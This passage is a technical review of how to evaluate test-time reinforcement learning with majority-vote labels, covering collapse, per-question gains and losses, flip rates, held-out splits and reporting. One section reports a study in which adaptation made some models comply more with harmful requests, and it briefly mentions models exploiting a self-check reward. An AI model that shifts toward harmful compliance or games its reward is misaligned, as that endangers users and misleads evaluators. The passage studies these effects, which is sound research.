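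Quadrupling the number of responses more than tripled the loss. According to the paper, a larger group identifies the model's prevailing answer more reliably but doesn't make it correct, which matches the split of voting errors into bad luck and bias. Free-form replies may also be harder to vote on than numerical answers, which can be compared exactly. Two pieces of advice can agree in substance but differ in every word, so the vote depends on how the program groups them. Bland replies that ignore the user's preference might also be the easiest to agree on. IntentQA's answers are free text as well, but they are short phrases, and its scores barely moved. A drop in score alone isn't enough to determine which kind of collapse occurred, or whether the replies had become alike at all.

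In the paper's own method, a frozen copy of the same model compares candidate answers in pairs and looks for evidence in the conversation that favors one over the other, regardless of how many responses gave each answer. With 4 responses per question, the same number of passes and no labels, this method raised the PrefEval score from 44.72 to 73.70, so the questions themselves did not prevent improvement.

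## Finding the damage that a rising average hides

Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions before TTRL and on 52 afterwards. The table sorts these questions by whether the majority answer was right before and after.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total after | 52 | 48 | 100 |

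The model now fails ten questions that it used to get right. The average doesn't show this because its change depends only on gains minus losses, here 22 − 10. A run that gained 12 questions and lost none would produce the same two scores, as would one that gained 52 and lost all 40 that the model originally got right. A before-and-after table distinguishes these cases, using the same per-question results needed to compute the two scores.

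Luck affects the counts inside the table more than the totals. If an evaluator scores one random response per question, a question that the model solves half the time has a one-in-four chance of moving from right to wrong even without training. Forty such questions would produce about ten false losses and ten false gains. Scoring the majority answer over many samples removes most of this noise, and evaluators can measure what remains by comparing two such runs of the unadapted model.

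### Tracking every question

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with TTRL on four mathematics benchmarks. Their overall figures combine the three models' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The models could solve 44.5% of the questions both before and after training, learned to solve 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%. Degraded questions outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the headline gains are "largely an illusion of learning".

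The paper sorts questions by "label accuracy", by which it means the share of a question's sampled responses that match the true answer. Other papers usually use the term for the share of questions with a correct pseudo-label. The initial value is the average over the first three checkpoints, and the final value is the average over the last five.

| Class | Initial share correct | Final share correct |
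|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 0.7 | At least 0.6 |
| Degraded | At least 0.5 | More than 0.2 below the initial share |
| Learned | Below 0.15 | At least 0.5 |
| Marginal degraded | 0.15 to 0.7 | More than 0.15 below the initial share |
| Marginal stable | 0.15 to 0.7 | At most 0.15 below the initial share |
| Always wrong | Below 0.15 | Below 0.5 |

By these definitions, the model gets a degraded question right less often, but its majority answer may still be correct. A question that falls from 100% to 75% counts as both degraded and always right, so the classes overlap, and a question that falls from 75% to 58% fits none of them. The thresholds also treat gains and losses differently. A question that falls from 50% to 29% counts as degraded, but one that rises from 20% to 100% counts as "marginal stable", a class meant for questions with no significant change.

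These flaws probably had little effect on the MATH-500 results. Llama's accuracy on the degraded questions fell by an average of 63 percentage points, so it did end up answering the typical one wrong most of the time. For both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, the published shares imply that at most about two of the 500 questions were in the marginal stable class, so that class can't include many large gains.

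The 31-to-1 ratio depends much more on a single run. The percentages imply about 343 degraded cases among 1,590 combinations of model and question, and 269 of them come from Llama on MATH-500. Without that run, the ratio would be 7 to 1, with about 74 degraded cases and 10 learned ones. Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 has four degraded cases and two learned ones.

### Two measures that disagree

In the Llama run on MATH-500, 53.8% of the questions degraded while pass@1 rose from 43.9 to 52.1. Lin and colleagues present this as a case of an average masking damage to individual questions, but the figures can't all describe the same model. The degraded questions alone would have lowered the average by

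$$0.538 \times 63 \approx 34 \text{ points}.$$

For the score to rise by 8.2 points, the other 46.2% of questions would have had to gain 91 points on average. But most of those were always wrong and showed no average change. Across all six classes, the average share of correct responses fell by about 36 points. Even if every degraded question had started at 100%, the model's final accuracy could have been at most about 31%, well below 52.1%.

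Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar but smaller discrepancy. Its class figures imply a fall of about 9 points on MATH-500, but its reported pass@1 rose from 77.2 to 81.0. Lin and colleagues attribute the rising scores to sharpening on questions the models could already solve. But the share of correct responses on the always-right questions fell by 4 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen.

The two measures may come from different checkpoints, runs or sampling settings. The Llama run may have improved and then collapsed, with the reported pass@1 measured before the collapse. This is plausible because Lin and colleagues trained for 30 passes through MATH-500, three times as many as Zuo and colleagues, and updated the weights on mini-batches of one, which He and colleagues found speeds up collapse. If so, an ordinary accuracy curve run to the end of training would have shown the damage.

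Wang and colleagues got a very different result with the same Llama model and benchmark. After adaptation, Llama still solved about 90% of the questions that its initial majority vote had answered correctly, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept nearly all of its initially solved questions. The paper doesn't specify whether these curves come from TTRL or from the group's own variant. In the run by Lin and colleagues, 269 of the 283 questions in the degraded and always-right classes degraded. Both groups found losses, but the sizes differ so much that the ratio of 31 to 1 shouldn't be quoted as a general property of TTRL.

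### The extinction window and the flip rate

Lin and colleagues explain the losses by what they call the correct-answer extinction window. This is a short period early in training when the correct answer still wins some votes or at least holds a sizable minority, before a wrong answer takes over for good. On the MATH-500 questions that ended up degraded or always wrong for Llama, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training.

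As a warning sign they propose the flip rate, which measures how often a question's pseudo-label changes. With $\hat{y}_i^{\,s}$ as the pseudo-label of question $i$ at vote $s$, it is

$$\text{FR}_i^t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,s} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,s-1}\big],$$

where $W$ is 5. If six successive votes give 12, 15, 12, 12, 15 and 15, the label has changed three times out of five and the flip rate is 60%. The flip rate for a whole benchmark is the share of questions whose label changed since the previous vote.

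A second quantity, the match rate, has two conflicting definitions in the paper. In the introduction, it is the share of questions whose majority answer is correct, which requires the true answers. In the description of the method, it is the share of responses that agree with the majority answer. This is the same as the majority share and needs no true answers.

A falling flip rate can be a warning sign of lock-in because the label changes only while two answers are close. Suppose each vote uses 64 responses, and the two leading answers have probabilities of 35% and 25%. Even without training, the winner would change between successive votes about a quarter of the time. At 50% and 20%, it would change about once in 500 votes. When the label stops changing, one answer has a clear lead, and each further update extends that lead.

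In the experiments, the flip rate fell before accuracy did. On MATH-500 with Llama, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. But the flip rate also falls when the correct answer wins. The vote curves come from questions selected because they ended badly, so the curves had to end low whatever the flip rate did. A better test would take every question whose flip rate collapsed and count how many settled on the right answer. The flip rate also can't detect a wrong answer that has led every vote from the start, because the label never changes.

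Lin and colleagues report that methods that suppressed flips early went on to score higher, and they call this causal evidence. On AMC, however, their method scored 53.8 and TTRL scored 52.4, a difference of about one question out of 83. They describe the final scores of all five methods as nearly identical.

### What each signal can detect

An evaluator with the answer key can compute every signal in the next table after training, but someone adapting a model to questions with unknown answers can use only the first four.

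| Signal | Needs true answers? | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | No | Growing agreement within a question | Whether the answer is right |
| Flip rate | No | Votes that are still close | A wrong answer that has always led |
| Entropy | No | Text becoming more predictable | A constant answer after varied text |
| Response length | No | Missing reasoning or repetitive padding | Errors in responses of normal length |
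| Reward accuracy | Yes | Responses that earn the wrong reward | Wrong labels, if most other answers are also wrong |
| Transition counts | Yes | Questions gained and lost | Changes too small to alter the majority answer |
| pass@k | Yes | Correct answers the model no longer finds | A wrong answer overtaking the correct one |

Evaluators should wait until training is over to compute the last three, to avoid the problem described earlier of choosing checkpoints by test accuracy.

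A confident, stable error can pass all four label-free checks. When Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to AIME 2025, the majority share rose steadily towards 1 although nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong. Anyone watching only the agreement would have thought the training was going well. Accuracy eventually fell to zero, but even the average score gave little warning because it had started at 0.8%.

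Repeating the training with true answers can show whether agreement is rising faster than accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *From the Inside Out*, using Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The majority share rose much faster with voting than with true answers. With voting, it reached its limit at around step 125, and accuracy leveled off soon after. The final scores were 22.1 with voting and 62.7 with true answers.

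That gap of about 41 points contrasts with the nearly identical curves that Zuo and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Yang and colleagues also found a small gap for that model and benchmark, 81.5 against 84.1. The harm from relying on votes therefore varies greatly, probably with how often the first votes are right. Yang and colleagues interpret the faster rise in agreement as a preference for consistent wrong answers, but the majority share would also rise if the model were settling on correct answers, so it isn't enough evidence on its own.

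Neither high nor low entropy reliably shows whether training will succeed. Entropy was high in the collapse on DAPO described earlier. He et al. also compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a distilled model of the same size that had already learned long reasoning. The base model started with higher entropy, but its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while the distilled model's stayed above 80%. They conclude that entropy reflects the sharpening process but doesn't determine whether it will succeed.

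They also compare models by how soon each collapses during majority-vote training, using their 1% threshold for reward accuracy. They call this measure the Model Collapse Step and propose it as a way to predict, with little compute, how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more. With settings chosen to hasten collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training on true answers.

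He and colleagues present this indicator as requiring no ground-truth labels, but measuring reward accuracy requires them even though the training does not. A label-free version might combine a majority share near 1 with a sharp fall in the number of distinct answers across the questions. Someone would first have to check that it ranks models in the same order as the original.

### Answers the model can no longer find

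Training can also remove correct answers that were already rare, and this loss barely affects pass@1. Suppose the correct answer to a hard question makes up 3% of a model's responses, roughly the share estimated earlier for AIME 2024 questions on which the correct answer lost the vote. In 32 attempts, the model has a 62% chance of producing it. If training cuts the share to 0.1%, pass@1 on that question falls by less than three points, but pass@32 falls from 62% to 3%.

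*Steepest Paths First* found this pattern on held-out questions, where longer majority-vote training left pass@1 well above its starting level and pass@32 below its own. The loss matters a lot to someone who can check many attempts, for example by running candidate programs against tests, but little to someone who will submit a single answer or the majority vote. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k is much less informative because 32 random guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.

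### Harm outside the benchmark

Adaptation might also change behavior that the benchmark doesn't test. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) adapted five small Qwen and Llama chat models to AMC and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Training on the mathematics alone had little effect. Across three sets of requests, 14 of the 15 compliance rates moved by six percentage points or less, and the other fell by 30 points.

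The changes were larger when the researchers added other prompts to the adaptation set, as might happen if a company trained a model on whatever its users sent. With harmful requests mixed in, models that usually refused did so more often, and one model that usually complied did so more often. Khattar and colleagues describe this as amplification of existing behavior. Amplification doesn't explain every result, however, because another model complied with 74% of one set of requests before training and with none afterwards. They suggest that refusals win votes easily because they tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses vary. When they added ordinary instruction-following prompts instead, the three models they tested became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

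Adding harmful requests also hurt performance in mathematics. AMC accuracy finished 1.5 to 14 points below that of ordinary TTRL, and one Llama model often gave stock responses ending in 0, whatever the question. Some of the smaller losses may reflect less training on mathematics. The researchers extended these runs from 250 steps to 350 to make up for the extra prompts, but the adaptation set was 60% larger, so matching the original amount of mathematics training would have taken 400 steps.

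### What repairs achieve

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to act while the correct answer still has some support. It reduces the weight of questions whose labels keep changing, and on those questions it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the responses. When a once-contested question settles on one answer, TTRL-Guard skips most further updates on it. None of these rules uses the true answers, so they can also protect wrong minority answers or interrupt the reinforcement of correct answers.

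On MATH-500 with Llama, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded questions, including marginal ones, from 60.2% to 28.0%. The always-right share rose from 2.8% to 32.0%, but the learned share rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so TTRL-Guard mainly preserved what the model could already do. The next table gives average pass@1 over the four benchmarks and includes SCOPE, a 2025 method that uses the model's confidence in its responses to help decide the vote.

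| Model | Unadapted | TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

Both repairs helped Llama by about five points. With Qwen2.5-7B, SCOPE did no better than plain voting. TTRL-Guard's most prominent result is a 54% relative improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025, from 15.6 to 24.1, or between two and three problems. Lin and colleagues warn that settings tuned on one dataset may work less well on another. Retuning them by accuracy would require labeled questions, which a user of TTRL may not have.

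Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, replace the vote with a search for responses that support one another. Two responses are linked only if they reach the same answer, and the link is stronger if their reasoning uses similar wording and the model was confident in both. If confidence is equal, a group of $n$ correct responses can beat a larger group of $m$ wrong ones only if

$$c_{\text{correct}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}},$$

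where $c$ is the typical strength of the links within a group. Eight correct responses facing 24 wrong ones would need links about 3.3 times as strong. Higher confidence in the correct responses lowers this threshold, but higher confidence in the wrong ones raises it. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved on the unadapted model by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. As Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge, it can't help when the responses already agree or when no coherent group of correct ones exists.

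Other repairs try to slow convergence or prevent forgetting. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions with very few distinct answers, which raised average scores by less than a point on each of five models. When all of a question's responses agree for the first time, Wang and colleagues save them. If a later vote favors a different answer, the model trains on the saved responses instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's final score on MATH-500 from 56.3 to 58.4, but the rule also preserves unanimous answers that are wrong.

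Tool verification, one of the alternatives Lin and colleagues list, adds evidence from outside the vote. A program that checks a calculation can reject an answer no matter how many responses agree on it, but it won't detect the error if the model set up the wrong equation and solved it correctly.

He and colleagues tested a related approach in which the model checks its own work. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution is much easier to check than to find, and few competition problems are as easy to check. They trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, using the model's own judgments as rewards, and tested them on 1,000 others. Reward accuracy dropped at around step 200 as the models began to exploit the checker, then recovered to above 50% while true accuracy kept rising. Both models finally scored well above versions trained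 on a confidence reward. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, whereas its instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

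## Testing on questions held out from adaptation

Tracking individual questions shows which answers changed during training, but not whether a gain would carry over to new questions. To test this, an evaluator has to keep some questions out of the adaptation set and score the adapted weights on them. If the held-out questions come from the same source as the adaptation questions, the score on the adaptation questions minus the score on the held-out questions estimates the transductive gap.

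### A single split

The simplest protocol takes one training run:

1. Divide the benchmark at random into halves A and B, with a similar mix of difficulty levels in each.
2. Score the starting model on both halves.
3. Adapt the model to half A without answers, using settings and a stopping point chosen beforehand.
4. Score the adapted model on both halves.

Suppose the starting model scores 40% on both halves. After adapting to half A, it scores 60% on A and 57% on B, whose questions it never trained on. The gain is 20 points on A and 17 on B, so 17 of the 20 points are shared with other questions and 3 are specific to those in A.

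The estimate of 3 points is very imprecise. With one answer per question, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{100}+\frac{0.57\times 0.43}{100}}\approx 7.0\text{ points},$$

so a 95% interval runs from about −11 to 17. Half B may simply contain harder questions. The 17 points are more secure, because they come from two models answering the same questions. If adaptation corrected 22 of B's answers and spoiled 5, the standard error of that gain is 4.9 points.

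Even with thousands of questions, a split can't show why part of the gain extends to held-out questions. That part could come from better reasoning, from learning the answer format, or from memorized answers, since a model that saw the benchmark in pretraining probably saw both halves. Near-duplicate questions on opposite sides of the split also make the gap between the two halves look smaller than it is.

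### Swapping the halves

A second run starts from the original weights and adapts to half B. Every question then has one score from a model that trained on it and one from a model that didn't. The table shows one set of percentage scores that would average to the example's 40, 60 and 57.

| Questions | Starting model | Model adapted to A | Model adapted to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 43 | 64 | 60 |
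| Half B | 37 | 54 | 56 |

The model adapted to A would on its own suggest a gap of 64 − 54 = 10 points, and the model adapted to B a gap of 56 − 60 = −4. Half A is easier, as the starting model's scores also suggest. Comparing the two adapted models on the same questions removes that difference:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(64-60)+(56-54)\big]=3 .$$

It also cancels out luck in training. If the model adapted to A happened to be better at everything, its lead would raise the difference on half A and lower the difference on half B by the same amount.

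The estimate becomes more precise as well. Suppose that on 18 of the 200 questions only the model that had trained on the question gets it right, and on 12 only the other model does. The gap is still 3 points, but its standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.03^2}{200}}\approx 2.7\text{ points},$$

for an interval of about −2 to 8. This still includes zero. To bring the standard error down to 1.5 points, the swapped design would need about 660 questions in total and the single split about 4,300. These figures leave out some of the variation between training runs, so the evaluator should repeat the procedure with several seeds and several random splits.

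### More than two folds

Splitting a benchmark in half leaves only half of the questions for adaptation. With $k$ folds, the evaluator divides the benchmark into $k$ equal parts and adapts the model $k$ times, each time on all parts but one, then scores it on the part left out. The next table shows how much computation this would take on AIME 2024 with the settings of Zuo and colleagues, who used 80 passes and 64 responses per question.

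| Protocol | Runs | Adaptation set | Questions with a held-out score | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 1 | 15 | 15 | 76,800 |
| Swapped halves | 2 | 15 | 30 | 153,600 |
| Five folds | 5 | 24 | 30 | 614,400 |
| Thirty folds | 30 | 29 | 30 | 4,454,400 |

Adapting to each half of the 30 problems and testing on the other half takes no more sampling than adapting to all 30 once. Using five folds takes four times as much sampling but lets each model adapt to 24 problems instead of 15. Any two of the five models have 18 adaptation problems in common, so their errors are correlated, and an interval that treats the folds as independent will be too narrow. Like the simpler splits, five-fold testing does not detect memorized answers or near-duplicate problems.

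### The split-half test on MATH-500

Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 once, adapting models to 250 questions and testing them on the other 250. They list 11 models, nine of them from the Qwen family and none with more than 3 billion parameters. When accuracy on the held-out questions is plotted against accuracy on the adapted ones, the models fall close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The fitted line is slightly below the diagonal, so accuracy was slightly lower on the held-out half, the direction expected from transductive leakage.

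Wang and Heckel describe the two sets of scores as almost perfectly correlated, but the correlation would be perfect even if every model did exactly 10 points worse on the held-out half. The relevant evidence is how close the scores are to the diagonal, and it is less precise than 11 models might suggest. If all the models shared one split, as the description implies, a harder held-out half would lower all their scores on it together. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two halves of 250 questions is about 4 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a gap of zero from one of several points.

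The training was also fairly light. Wang and Heckel set the learning rate to a fifth of the one in their main experiments because the adaptation set was smaller, and 300 steps of four questions each amount to about five passes through the 250 questions. Still, majority-vote training often raises small Qwen models' scores on this benchmark by 20 to 40 points. A gap of a few points would mean that training on particular questions contributes only a small part of such a gain.

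### Transfer to another benchmark

An evaluator can instead adapt a model to one benchmark and test it on another. This shows whether the model learned anything general and whether training harmed its performance elsewhere. It doesn't measure the transductive gap, since the two sets of questions come from different sources.

The published results mostly show some transfer. Scores on other benchmarks rose in the cross-benchmark tests by Zuo and colleagues, and also when He and colleagues adapted a small Qwen model to 40 AMC problems. At least part of the gain therefore extends beyond the questions used for adaptation, but these results don't show how large that part is.

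A better comparison keeps the test questions fixed and changes the adaptation set. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports scores that allow this comparison for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The paper tests TTRL and its own method, CANON, in which a frozen copy of the model reads a solution that reached the majority answer, and the model learns to match that copy's next-token probabilities without seeing the solution. The scores are averages over 32 responses.

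| Test and method | Before | Adapted to AMC | Adapted to the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, TTRL | 32.5 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024, CANON | 32.5 | 39.5 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025, CANON | 30.1 | 32.6 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, CANON | 43.9 | 48.9 | 54.6 |

Adapting to AMC produced between 44% and 62% of the gain from adapting to the test itself. The rest of the gain includes the effects of practicing on the exact questions and of practicing on AIME-style questions, which would also help with new AIME problems. The adaptation sets also differ in size, from 30 to 198 questions, and TTRL's 39.3 comes from its best checkpoint.

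Gkountouras and colleagues also trained the model with TTRL on 339 mathematics problems from outside AIME 2024. It then scored 39.4 on AIME 2024, the same as after training on AIME 2024 itself. For this model, a larger set of outside problems was as useful as the test questions, though the run took 34.5 GPU-hours. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the comparison is rough.

Gains seem to shrink as the test questions become less similar to those used for adaptation. Gkountouras and colleagues used CANON to adapt Qwen3.5-4B to one part of OmniMath, a collection of olympiad problems. The model gained 9.2 points on the problems it trained on, 4.9 on harder problems from the same collection, and 0.6 on a different mathematics benchmark. However, it gained 3.9 points on GPQA Diamond, which isn't a mathematics benchmark.

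Testing on problems newer than the model addresses the concern that it memorized the answers. On 29 problems from AIME 2026, adapting to AMC with CANON raised the majority-vote score from 51.7% to 58.6%, a gain of two problems. The change in pass@1 was within the noise.

### Why thirty questions remain an open case

These results don't show how large the gap is for TTRL on AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through its 30 problems, compared with about five in the split-half test, and longer training on a small set may add mostly question-specific gains. Gkountouras and colleagues observed this when they trained their model on AMC with the true answers. Between steps 60 and 180, its AMC score rose by 7.9 points, while its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond changed by 1.3, −1.4 and 2.2 points. Training on majority answers might behave differently, since the labels can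 be wrong and the training signal disappears once the responses agree.

The idea of localized overfitting from He and colleagues is incomplete, but it implies that much of the gain is specific to the adapted questions, which also points to a larger gap on small sets.

Splitting AIME 2024 would not resolve the matter, because the standard error of the gap would be about 18 points for a single split. With swapped halves, it would be about 7 points, again assuming that the two models disagree on 15% of questions. A better design would be to adapt the model to each year's contest separately and score each adapted version on all the years. Five years of contests provide 150 problems, which would lower the standard error to about 3 points while keeping 30 problems in each adaptation set. Using only contests held after the model's release would also reduce the risk that the model has memorized the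 answers.

### Predicting before adapting

Many users need answers as their questions arrive. The matching protocol scores each question before the model trains on it:

1. When a batch of questions $Q_t$ arrives, answer it with the current weights $\theta_{t-1}$ and record the answers for scoring.
2. Adapt the weights to the batch without its true answers, which gives $\theta_t$.
3. Carry the new weights over to the next batch.

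Over $T$ batches of equal size, the score is

$$P=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{acc}(\theta_{t-1},Q_t).$$

In prequential evaluation, the model answers each batch of questions before training on it. The statistician Philip Dawid coined the name in 1984 from "predictive" and "sequential". If MATH-500 were split into ten batches of 50, the unadapted model would answer the first batch, and a model trained on the other 450 problems would answer the last. The scores of successive batches would show whether adaptation helps later users and whether the model eventually collapses. The average score across batches understates how good the final model is, because it includes the early batches. It also leaves out any benefit to a user who is willing to wait until the model has trained on their question.

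The order of the questions and the batch size can change the result. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which test-time adaptation was sensitive to batch size and to correlation between successive inputs. An evaluator should therefore average results over several random orders, unless the real questions have a natural order worth preserving.

Timing errors are easy to make and can be large. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which models predict future interactions in a network, such as which music genres a person will listen to. They distinguished when a model must make a prediction from when the true outcome becomes available, and found that all four datasets gave models information too early. In one, the evaluation program processed a year's trade between countries before requesting a prediction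 of it, so a simple counter got a perfect score. In the other three, correcting the timing lowered the scores of methods that used past outcomes by 3% to 17% and changed the rankings. The equivalent mistake with TTRL would be to train on a batch before recording the model's answers to it.

### Adaptation prompts, a hidden grader and a separate test

*SERPO*, which extends TTRL to open-ended questions, has one of the clearest formal setups. During adaptation, Wang and colleagues allow a method to use only a fixed set of prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{adapt}}$, the model's responses to them, and quantities derived from these. The method builds a reward from this material and trains the model to raise the average reward of its responses.

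After adaptation, a hidden grader scores new responses to the prompts used for adaptation. A second set, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, contains none of those prompts and is used to measure transfer. The grader's scores never affect the rewards or the choice of prompts, stopping point or checkpoint. In most tests, the grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with the benchmark's official rubric, a checklist for marking answers.

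SERPO replaces the vote with checklists that a frozen copy of the model writes for each prompt and revises during training. The comparison methods include a vote on each response's main recommendation and "claim consensus", which rewards a response for making claims that at least half of the responses support. Another run trained with the official grading rubrics and a stronger judge. The researchers adapted Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to HealthBench and, separately, to ResearchQA, a set of questions that call for long scientific answers. They tested each adapted model on two other benchmarks. The table gives the average of the reported changes, in points.

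| Source of the reward | Adapted prompts (4 results) | Other benchmarks (8 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on responses | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Claim consensus | +12.6 | −0.1 |
| SERPO | +18.3 | +2.6 |
| Official rubrics and stronger judge | +23.7 | +1.1 |

Claim consensus did well on the adapted prompts but produced no average gain elsewhere. Access to the mark scheme produced the largest gain on the adapted prompts but less transfer than SERPO did.

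The difference between the two columns is not the transductive gap, because the benchmarks test different skills. MedQA, for example, is multiple-choice, so a model could get much better at writing medical advice without improving on it. Wang and colleagues adapted the model to a 500-prompt subset of HealthBench, and they could have held out a sample of the remaining prompts for testing. A third column with scores on that sample would show how much of the 18.3-point gain came from practice on particular prompts and how much from learning to write the kind of answer that scores well on HealthBench.

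### Objections to holding questions out

Some researchers consider held-out scores irrelevant. *Dual Consensus* (2026), which proposes a two-stage vote, says test-time adaptation has an "immunity to overfitting concerns". That is right for a user like the company with 500 bid questions, so the transductive score should stay in the report. Readers who want to predict performance on other questions also need the held-out score.

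Training on the test questions does not guarantee improvement on them either. *JURY-RL* (2026), which supplements voting with formal proofs, includes a comparison in which Qwen2.5-7B adapted to AIME 2024 and AMC by majority vote for 30 passes. On both benchmarks, its performance rose slightly and then fell below its starting level. Zuo and colleagues reported large gains on both benchmarks for a model of the same name, so the settings and the stopping point evidently matter.

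Splitting the benchmark shrinks the adaptation set, so the scores reflect a weaker procedure than the one people would use. The gap is still correct for the smaller procedure, because both of its scores come from models that adapted to sets of the same size. To estimate the gap for the full benchmark, an evaluator can use more folds, or repeat the swapped design with, for example, 60, 125 and 250 questions per set and see how the gap changes. Smaller sets get fewer updates if the number of passes is fixed, while the model practices each question more often if the number of updates is fixed. Running both versions would show which difference matters. Where suitable problems exist, the evaluator can also restore the adaptation set to its original size by adding outside problems of the same kind.

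Majority-vote training can collapse, and the surest way to stop in time is to track accuracy on questions with known answers. The hardest objection is that using labels seems to defeat the purpose of a label-free method. In their run on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the problems, about 174, as a labeled validation set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the validation set and all their test sets, so stopping at the validation peak kept test accuracy close to its best.

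These labels don't invalidate a held-out score if the validation questions are separate from the held-out ones. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these roles in a related setting, where a model revises the program that organizes another model's calls and tools. They use one set of questions to provide feedback for the revisions and another to score the candidate programs, though the two sets may be the same. The final evaluation uses questions from neither set. When they pick the best of several candidates by its held-out score, they label the result an "oracle" score.

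The method is no longer label-free, however, so a fair baseline would train on the same 174 labeled problems. Rahman and colleagues got large gains from training on only eight.

A validation set also can't detect every kind of damage. It detected the collapse on DAPO because accuracy fell everywhere. In He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong majority answers, accuracy fell only on the adapted questions, so a validation set of other problems would have given no reason to stop training.

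Without labels, the remaining option is to fix the stopping point in advance. *TTPO* (2026) instead trains its own method for 100 steps, saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, and reports the best one. If four checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the best score would be about 2.7 points too high on average. Reporting the best checkpoint can also raise some methods' scores more than others'. In a longer run in *SERPO*, claim consensus scored 69.92 on ResearchQA at its best checkpoint but finished at 63.75, while the SERPO method finished within 0.1 points of its best. Reporting only the best checkpoints would have hidden most of SERPO's lead.

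### What to report

A report of a test-time training result should include:

1. **Starting scores.** The unadapted model's pass@1 and maj@n on the adaptation set and the held-out set, with its best prompt and decoding settings. Someone deciding whether to adapt needs to know what a vote alone would achieve.
2. **Adapted scores on both sets.** The same two metrics after training, with held-out questions from the same source, and the gap with its standard error. Swapped halves should be the default, since they add little cost. Scores on other benchmarks are a useful addition but not a substitute.
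3. **Transition counts.** The number of questions whose majority answer went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, for each set.
4. **The stopping rule.** A number of steps or a label-free criterion that the researchers fixed before seeing any test accuracy, and the score of the checkpoint it selects. Gkountouras and colleagues chose their learning rates on separate OmniMath problems and trained CANON for exactly one pass.
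5. **Labels.** Every use of true answers before the final scoring, including for choosing the temperature or the learning rate.
6. **Seeds.** Several training runs, with their spread. Repeated evaluations of one trained model, such as the three behind each score in *SERPO*, measure only luck in sampling the answers.
7. **Compute.** The number of responses and updates, and the GPU-hours. On AMC, Gkountouras and colleagues' TTRL run took 8.1 GPU-hours and CANON took 1.2, while a 30-pass SERPO run took about 80 for the smaller model and 144 for the larger one.
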